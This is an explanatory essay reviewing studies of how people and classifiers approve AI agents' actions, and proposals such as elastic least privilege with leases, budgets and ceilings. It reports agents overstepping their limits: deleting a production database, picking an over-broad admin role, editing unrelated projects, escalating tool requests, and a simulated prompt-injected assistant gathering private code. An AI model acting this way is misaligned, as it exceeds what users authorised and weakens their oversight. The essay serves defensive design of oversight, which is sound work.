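Anthropic tested whether people would stop a harmful command by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that approves or blocks commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

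The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Tiredness or habit could explain that fall, but shorter sessions would have solved only a small part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

Having a person review commands as well as the classifier would have made almost no difference either. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

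Anthropic sells the classifier as part of Claude Code and published these results when it made the classifier the default for most subscribers. A later release extended that default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. A classifier that blocked every command would also have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands this one blocked in the study.

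Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the auto mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the classifier missed most overreaching actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous about the permitted scope or risk.

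Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. That advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to do them carefully. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those users probably just wanted a different design, so not every rejected plan means that someone caught a mistake. But the higher rate suggests that people who approve nearly every command still read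 plans for a whole job and object to some of them.

Frequent prompts can also lead users to give an agent more access. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Each of those clicks turns permission for one action into a standing privilege. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and concluded that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offer little transparency or control.

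### Rules that people set in advance

A company could try to reduce the number of prompts by having people decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

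One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

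| Design | Excessive actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The advance rules did worst because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the action when the prompt came. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

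People who had written rules also approved more of the excessive actions they were asked about, 66.8% compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. A selection effect could explain part of this gap, but not all of it. Participants who felt strongly about a category could choose "never" and would then see no prompts about it. But even when the automatic decisions are included, 60.4% of the excessive actions went ahead, 20 percentage points more than in the group asked about every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already taken precautions, but the study did not test this.

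Participants' choices about private information show how reluctant people are to commit to a fixed rule. Of 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Both actions in this category were excessive, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with any of the day's tasks. But participants did not know what the assistant would try to read, so keeping the choice open was reasonable. An administrator who writes access rules for an agent also doesn't know in advance what it will try to do.

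### Why approval worked better in Yan's study

In Yan's study, people asked to approve or reject each action stopped 59.6% of the excessive ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The 59.6% includes a harmless phone call to an airport, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Without that call, participants blocked 68% of the excessive actions.

The share of bad requests probably explains more of the difference than session length does. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were excessive, so participants soon had reason to expect another. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones, which is much closer to normal work. Yan's session was also short, with 18 prompts that took about eight seconds each, but length can't be the main reason, because Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even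 early in their sessions.

The participants also had different tasks. Yan's were there to supervise the assistant and had just answered questions about what they would want it to do, whereas Anthropic's testers were doing a coding task that the prompts interrupted. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command.

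A third experiment suggests that the content of the prompt makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records several steps earlier.

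Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
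| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

These volunteers had short sessions, many unsafe requests and no other work, but they still approved more than half of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description. Showing them more information roughly halved that rate. The benefit of reorganising the information is less certain, because the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The better screens took about twice as long to use as the plainest one, which matters when an agent sends requests all day.

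Sometimes even a careful reader can't find the danger in the text of a request. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", a common command that usually removes a program's temporary files and rebuilds it. A file in the project defines what "clean" deletes. In one project, "clean" deletes only the temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. An approver who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

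Their solution runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows a second model what changed. This cut harmful outcomes to 7.8% on a set of tasks with hidden dangers, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. A production system is harder to copy than a coding project, so an approver there would often have to rely on a prediction, such as the dry run that Google's Actus performs.

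Inattention and uninformative prompts have both contributed to real accidents. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with the user's review were one of the causes in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompt had not made the command's effect clear. Some reports involved both. People rarely publish reports of prompts that worked, so these numbers do not show how often approval fails.

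### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

Asking people to approve every request may be less safe than asking them to approve only some, if they become less careful with each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. A program called a guard scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions run, and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

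The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C. After that, each further review makes them 2 percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%. If ℓ is the number of actions they have reviewed so far, their reliability is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore 60% reliable at 45 reviews (1 − 0.02 × 20) and 20% reliable at 65 or more.

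If the guard sends too few actions for review, dangerous ones run without review, but if it sends too many, harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention and the reviewer approves dangerous ones later. Turan tried different thresholds to find the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the person reviews everything |
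|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore peaks when the reviewer sees between about two-thirds and three-quarters of the actions. Those shares mean little for a real company because they depend on the guard, a set of deliberately difficult actions, and a fatigue curve that Turan assumed instead of measuring. Turan says that the peak itself follows from the assumed curve. The formula also omits the reviewer's recovery after a break.

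Anthropic's figures support the assumption that people get worse as requests accumulate, but not the assumption that they start out perfect. If a fresh reviewer catches only 17% of dangerous commands, sending them fewer requests can't raise that rate. A company with such reviewers would gain more by improving what reviewers see, or by removing dangerous permissions from the agent, than by finding the ideal number of requests.

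Reviewers may also disagree with one another when they aren't tired. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Real people might differ less or more, but such disagreement would matter in a system like Microsoft's PIM, where the first approver to respond decides. If a company named a cautious approver and a pragmatic one, the decision on a request could depend on which of them responded first.

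### Five requests a week and 200 a day

A calculation shows what this could mean for elevation. Suppose the team lead at the online shop approves requests for access to production. Her engineers send her 5 a week, and then the shop introduces an agent that sends her 200 every working day. She needs three minutes to check a request properly, which involves opening the ticket, looking at the alerts and considering whether a smaller role would do. She should refuse one request in every 100. The numbers are invented, but the catch rates in the last two rows are close to those of Yan's participants and of Anthropic's testers late in a session.

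| | 5 requests a week | 200 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to check them properly | 15 minutes a week | 10 hours a day |
| Requests in a year of 260 working days | 260 | 52,000 |
| Requests she should refuse | 2.6 | 520 |
| Bad requests approved if she catches 60% | About 1 | 208 |
| Bad requests approved if she catches 5% | About 2.5 | 494 |

She can't spend 10 hours a day on approvals. If she can spare one hour, she has 18 seconds for each request. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a similar 16 seconds with the plainest screen, and they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Even the best screen in that study would take her nearly two hours a day, and the volunteers who used it still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

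Most of the increase in bad approvals comes from the larger number of requests rather than her falling attention. If she stayed as careful as before, bad approvals would still rise from about 1 a year to 208. To keep them at 1 a year, she would have to catch 519 of the 520 bad requests, or 99.8%, and no group in any of these experiments came close to that rate. Training her or reminding her to concentrate would not be enough.

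The shop could divide the work among ten approvers, who would each spend an hour a day checking 20 requests. Each person's load would be manageable, but supervising a single agent would cost more than one full-time salary. The agent's repairs would also have to wait until an approver was free.

The comparison is partly unfair to the agent because an engineer usually requests a broad role, while an agent might ask for permission to restart one database, so a wrong approval would do less damage. If most of the 200 requests were that small, the team lead could reasonably let software grant the small ones and read only the others. Her queue would then be shorter and contain a higher share of bad requests, as in Yan's study. That might keep her more alert.

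### A justification that costs nothing to write

An approver with 18 seconds will probably rely on the justification, because it is the quickest part of the request to read. When an engineer writes it, even a sentence or two gives the approver some information, because it took some effort to write. But an agent can write a specific, well-organised paragraph for every request, including those it should not have made.

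Suppose that four in five requests are for access the requester needs, and that engineers give a convincing reason for 90% of those requests and 30% of the rest. The rate might be lower for unneeded access because engineers find it hard to be specific about a problem they haven't diagnosed. Of every 100 requests, 78 come with a convincing reason, and 72 of those are for needed access. An approver who reads a convincing reason can therefore raise her estimate that the access is needed from 80% to 92%. If an agent gives a convincing reason every time, she learns nothing from it about whether to approve, and her estimate should stay at 80%.

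Something similar has already happened to job applications. On Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, employers used to treat a cover letter that closely matched the job as a sign of a good worker. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that letters matched the job descriptions more closely after the site gave some workers an AI tool for writing them. But the correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers relied more on workers' job histories.

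Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to model hiring if written applications carried no information about ability. Employers in the model hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The comparison with access requests is loose, because job applicants compete with one another and so have a reason to exaggerate, which an agent asking for approval may not have.

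An agent can mislead an approver just by being mistaken. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it had needed approval, it would presumably have asked to delete a staging volume to fix a credential mismatch. That justification would have been sincere and specific, but it would have repeated the error that the approver needed to catch.

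Anthropic's classifier receives what the user asked for and the action the agent is trying to take, but not the agent's own messages or the results that its tools returned. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. When Anthropic included the messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that exceeded the user's request. But without them, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up or made up a detail that the user never mentioned, such as a job number.

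Hossain and colleagues follow the same principle for human approvers, whose evidence comes only from a monitor that records the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account of them. For an elevation request, this would mean showing the approver the alert, the ticket, the exact role and the agent's recent commands, all from systems that the agent can't edit. The agent's justification would still be useful for later review, and it could mention facts that software can check, such as an open incident.

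### From approving commands to granting access

No participant in these experiments was asked to give an agent a role for a limited time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, that make roughly similar requests, using dialogs to ask the user for broader access. But the published approval rates don't show how people respond to these requests in particular.

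The closest evidence is self-reported. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator access to a machine. A third said they had become less careful over time. Almost half said they read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's testers behaved, so respondents may have overstated their caution in other answers too.

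People might judge grants of access better than single commands. One grant can cover a whole repair, so the approver would receive fewer requests, and each would look more important. In this way, grants resemble the plans that Claude Code's users often reject. But unlike a plan, a request for a role describes only what the agent will be able to do, not what it will do. Anthropic's testers usually approved the dangerous command even though they could see it. Someone who approves an hour of administrator access sees no commands, unless the company also requires the agent to submit a plan and enforces it.

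An agent can also do more than its approver expected without exceeding its permissions. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who had reasonably approved an agent's work on one project but had given it access to the entire workspace, which was more than the task required. The agent changed other projects as well.

Anthropic describes a case where its classifier caught this kind of mismatch. An employee had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A person could have caught it too, but only if they knew what the role allowed. A request that described the role only as needed for billing access would have seemed to match what the employee had asked for.

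## Proposals for elevation without a person approving each request

If people can't check every request from a busy agent, a company could let software approve them instead. But automatic approval can bring back the standing privilege that elevation is meant to remove. Suppose the online shop's agent can get the database administrator role for an hour whenever it asks, and it asks again each time the hour runs out. With 24 requests a day, it holds the role for all 168 hours of the week, as if the shop had granted it permanently. If its repairs take 30 hours a week, it holds the role for 138 hours without needing it.

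Each of those requests may satisfy the shop's policy. To stop the agent from renewing access forever, the software also has to check the agent's previous access.

### How elastic least privilege works

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a design in which a program called the issuer gives an AI agent short-lived credentials for a company's existing systems. People set the limits in advance, and the issuer applies them to each request without asking anyone.

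The baseline is the small amount of access the agent always has. The agent's owner sets the envelope, which is the most access the agent can obtain without a policy change. The company's security team sets a ceiling, which forbids some operations and combinations of access outright.

In the paper's example, the ceiling forbids deleting repositories and making administrative changes. It also forbids any session that combines three kinds of access: reading text that strangers could have written, reading sensitive data, and changing things or sending information out. Each kind counts until the session ends, even if the agent gives it up, because the agent may still remember what it read.

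The issuer grants any access above the baseline as a lease. In the example, a read lease on one resource can last up to 60 minutes, and a write lease up to 20. The agent can end a lease early. The issuer deducts from a budget for every minute of every lease. The budget refills at a steady rate, and if it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra access at once.

Reading uses 1 unit a minute, writing uses 3, and administering (changing settings or other people's access) uses 9. The issuer multiplies these rates by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already contains. If the session has one of the combination's three kinds of access, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. If it has two, the multiplier is 3, and the issuer refuses the third.

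Each earlier request, including any that the issuer refused, also adds 25% of the basic price to the price of the next lease. This surcharge halves every 30 minutes.

If the agent keeps needing the same permission, the owner is eventually asked about it once instead of many times. For example, if the agent has leased a permission in eight of its last ten tasks, an audit of the issuer's log would propose adding it to the baseline, so the agent no longer has to lease it. The audit would also propose removing baseline permissions that the agent no longer uses. The owner would decide in both cases, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission but not that it can safely hold it all the time. Owners would also have to watch the overall size of the baseline, since a series of reasonable additions can turn it into another broad role.

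### One agent's budget, minute by minute

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a simulated coding assistant that has a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. Its user has 48 private repositories and works on two public ones. The baseline lets the assistant read the public repositories' issues, which strangers can write, so the multiplier starts at 1.5.

The user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in a public repository. The assistant first leases permission to read the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it has found the fault and requests permission to write. Writing to a public repository is the second of the three kinds of access, so the multiplier rises to 3 for both leases, and together they use 14 units a minute. The assistant finishes in another six minutes and gives up both leases, having used 93 units. If it had requested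 both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

In a later task, the assistant is summarising public issues when it reads one containing an attacker's hidden instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. It begins requesting read access to one private repository a minute. Private code is sensitive data, so the multiplier is again 3. The budget figures in the table come from applying the paper's formula and settings.

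| Minutes since the first request | Private repositories it can read | Cost per minute | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 600 |
| 2 | 3 | 12.6 | 597 |
| 4 | 5 | 24.5 | 577 |
| 6 | 7 | 40.4 | 530 |
| 8 | 8 | 49.3 | 450 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The issuer grants a lease only if the remaining budget would cover everything the agent would then hold for 10 minutes. With a ninth repository, the assistant would have used about 59 units a minute, so it needed 588 units for 10 minutes and had 450. The issuer sent that request to the owner and added the next 21 to it. The owner saw one request for 22 private repositories from an agent whose job was to summarise issues, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts. Ten minutes later the budget ran out, and the assistant lost access to the eight repositories it already held.

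The ceiling kept the code private by blocking the assistant's attempts to publish, both while the assistant could read the repositories and after it had lost access. The budget only limited how many repositories the assistant could read and for how long. Neither limit depends on why the agent is asking, so both would also restrain an agent that had misunderstood its task.

The same settings would stop some agents that renew constantly but not others. If each renewal counts as a new request, an agent that kept one write permission at the triple rate would run out of budget after 100 minutes and have to ask its owner. But a single read permission at the 1.5 rate, renewed every hour, would use about 1.6 units a minute, which is less than the refill, so the agent could keep it forever. That is acceptable for preventing accidents, since reading rarely breaks anything.

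### Risk tokens and access budgets for people

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied how the Defense Department protects secret information. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the group wanted the department to decide how much risk it could tolerate and then allow access up to that level, because avoiding all risk would stop all work. JASON suggested measuring risk in tokens. One token would cover the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day, and riskier kinds of access would require more tokens.

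Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, proposed letting employees buy and sell such tokens. Anticipating the objection that access prices would be guesses, they argued that every access rule rests on a guess about what is dangerous, and that a cap on tokens still limits the total damage if some guesses are wrong. But if a dangerous kind of access requires only a tenth of the tokens it should, the same number of tokens allows ten times as much harm.

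*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to roles, with hospitals as its main example. It cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which staff used an emergency override for 17% of the records they opened, far too many to audit. Under the paper's model, everything staff opened would use up some of a limited budget. They could open records outside their role without waiting for approval, but this would use more of the budget, such as five times the normal amount.

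Salim and colleagues also saw how this could burden people. A nurse would have to weigh opening each record against her remaining budget. She might avoid opening one she needed in case something more urgent came up later, or use up what was left of her budget before it expired. Administrators would have to price every task and estimate how often each person did it. They called for an empirical study of how people would react.

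Parkinson and colleagues argue that agents remove much of this burden. Software can compare the price of every possible action without getting tired, and a budget that refills every minute has no deadline to encourage a burst of spending. Cloud platforms already sort operations into a few classes, such as read and write, so a company can price each class instead of each task.

Salim and colleagues expected staff to save their access budgets because anyone who ran out early would be more likely to face an audit. An agent doesn't fear audits, so the issuer has to enforce the budget by cutting off access.

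### Rules without prices

A simpler approach is to approve requests automatically if they satisfy a written policy. Surapani and colleagues describe systems that grant access for a single action after checking who delegated the task, whether the operation is within scope, and whether its details and timing satisfy the policy. For example, the shop could let its agent restart the orders database during an open incident, but no more than twice a day. Nobody has to invent a price for such a rule, and engineers can test it thoroughly.

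However, software can apply the policy only to facts it can read. Surapani and colleagues point out that no vocabulary for recording the purpose a person approved is widely adopted. The shop's software could confirm that its policy allows a restart, but not that restarting the database is a sensible way to do what the engineer asked.

In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, Artis (2026) proposes that a program issue the agent a token for one task, lasting five minutes by default. The agent can renew the token only with the same scope or a narrower one. The program logs every renewal and allows only a fixed number of renewals. At five minutes each, a limit of 11 renewals would let the agent work for an hour before it needed a new token.

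This deals directly with the agent that renews forever, and a company could adopt it much more easily than a system of prices. But the program that launches the agent also states what scope the task needs. If the program always requests the widest scope its application may grant, the agent will get that scope. Unless the maximum applies to the whole task, the program could also launch a new agent with a new token whenever the old one reached its limit. Parkinson and colleagues avoid this by making an agent share its budget with any agents it launches. Artis is promoting their own design and gives no results from its use.

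After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes from 13 countries agreed on principles for managing agents. One was that an agent should need explicit authorisation to gain more access, instead of inheriting it from broader permissions set at deployment. That principle would rule out arrangements like the one at AWS, where Kiro had all the permissions of an engineer's role.

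The principle does not require a person to authorise each increase, so it seems compatible with automatic approval. The owner sets the envelope in advance, but the agent has to request each lease within it, and the issuer can refuse. The same group advised companies to set explicit points at which an agent must obtain new authorisation for actions outside its scope.

### Prices set by hand

An owner who adopts elastic least privilege has to choose the prices without an established way to calculate them. Parkinson and colleagues suggest replaying records of past tasks to find prices at which normal work rarely reaches the owner but a burst of unusual requests soon exhausts the budget. Their guarantee that an agent can't overspend holds for any positive prices, but it doesn't show that the budget is safe.

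Charging by the minute also does little to prevent quick accidents. The PocketOS agent deleted a production volume within nine seconds. At the highest rate for administrative access, 27 units a minute, nine seconds would use about 4 of the 600 units. The agent would need enough units for 10 minutes of access to get the lease, but it could return the lease right after the deletion and keep the rest of its budget. Only the ceiling, or approval for each use, would prevent the deletion.

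*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) instead proposes deducting an amount from a budget for each action, based on the loss that would probably remain after any attempt to undo it. All of a company's agents share one budget. In a simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure in total. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order was within its agent's own limit, but their combined exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit. The shared budget kept the total within the limit in all 300 runs.

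Operations agents could make the same kind of mistake if many of them, each with permission, restarted servers in response to one alert. Giving each agent a separate budget would not prevent this. But Mohammadi's method depends even more on accurate prices, because the company has to estimate the loss from each action. The real loss can exceed the budget if someone labels an action as a safer type than it is, or if one event makes many actions fail together.

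### Emergencies that exhaust the budget

A budget that stops a runaway agent can also stop an urgent repair. Suppose an owner allowed administrative access, which the paper's example forbids, and an agent needed it at the highest rate. Each lease could last 6 minutes and 40 seconds. Under the paper's other settings, the agent could renew once, so it would have to ask the owner after about 13 minutes. For comparison, Cloudflare's storage outage in February 2025 lasted 59 minutes.

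The surcharge for repeated requests would make this worse. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, many agents reacted to temporary errors by requesting more powerful tools. If an agent did that here, the surcharge would apply to the permission that finally let it fix the fault.

The example's ceiling could block a repair altogether. To diagnose a fault in the orders database, the shop's agent might read error messages containing text typed by strangers, and then sensitive customer orders. Restarting the database would be the third kind of access, so the issuer would refuse it however much budget remained. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate work can exceed this limit, and suggest that the owner approve an exception for each use.

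Mohammadi's simulation shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. The shared budget let through all the routine orders before the price alert, but only 14% of the burst that followed. That result was right for risky purchases but would be wrong for repairs during a large outage. Mohammadi would let an authorised person grant a separate, recorded allowance in such cases.

In Parkinson and colleagues' design, a request that exceeds the budget goes to the owner, who can grant extra units for that access only. In their example, the request expires if the owner doesn't answer within 30 minutes. Both designs still depend on a person at the busiest moments, as Google's does when Actus holds a risky repair for approval.

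### Whether agents respond to prices

The only reason an agent itself has to save its budget is that running out may prevent it from finishing its task. In the coding example, the assistant saved 147 units by reading before it asked to write, but Parkinson and colleagues wrote that behaviour into the simulation. They chose the settings to make the design's effects visible, and they describe the example as an illustration, not an empirical result. Nobody has yet reported using elastic least privilege with real agents.

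The nearest evidence comes from an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, in which labels stating each tool's privilege made agents less likely to choose a powerful tool too early. Labels of the same length that gave each tool's typical response time had no such effect, so the agents were responding to the stated privilege and not just to the extra text. But the experiment had no budget for agents to use up, so they could ignore the labels without penalty.

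A fuller test would compare agents that see prices but can ignore them with agents that lose access when they exceed a budget. If agents economise only when the budget is enforced, showing prices adds little, and a simple cap on renewals might work nearly as well.
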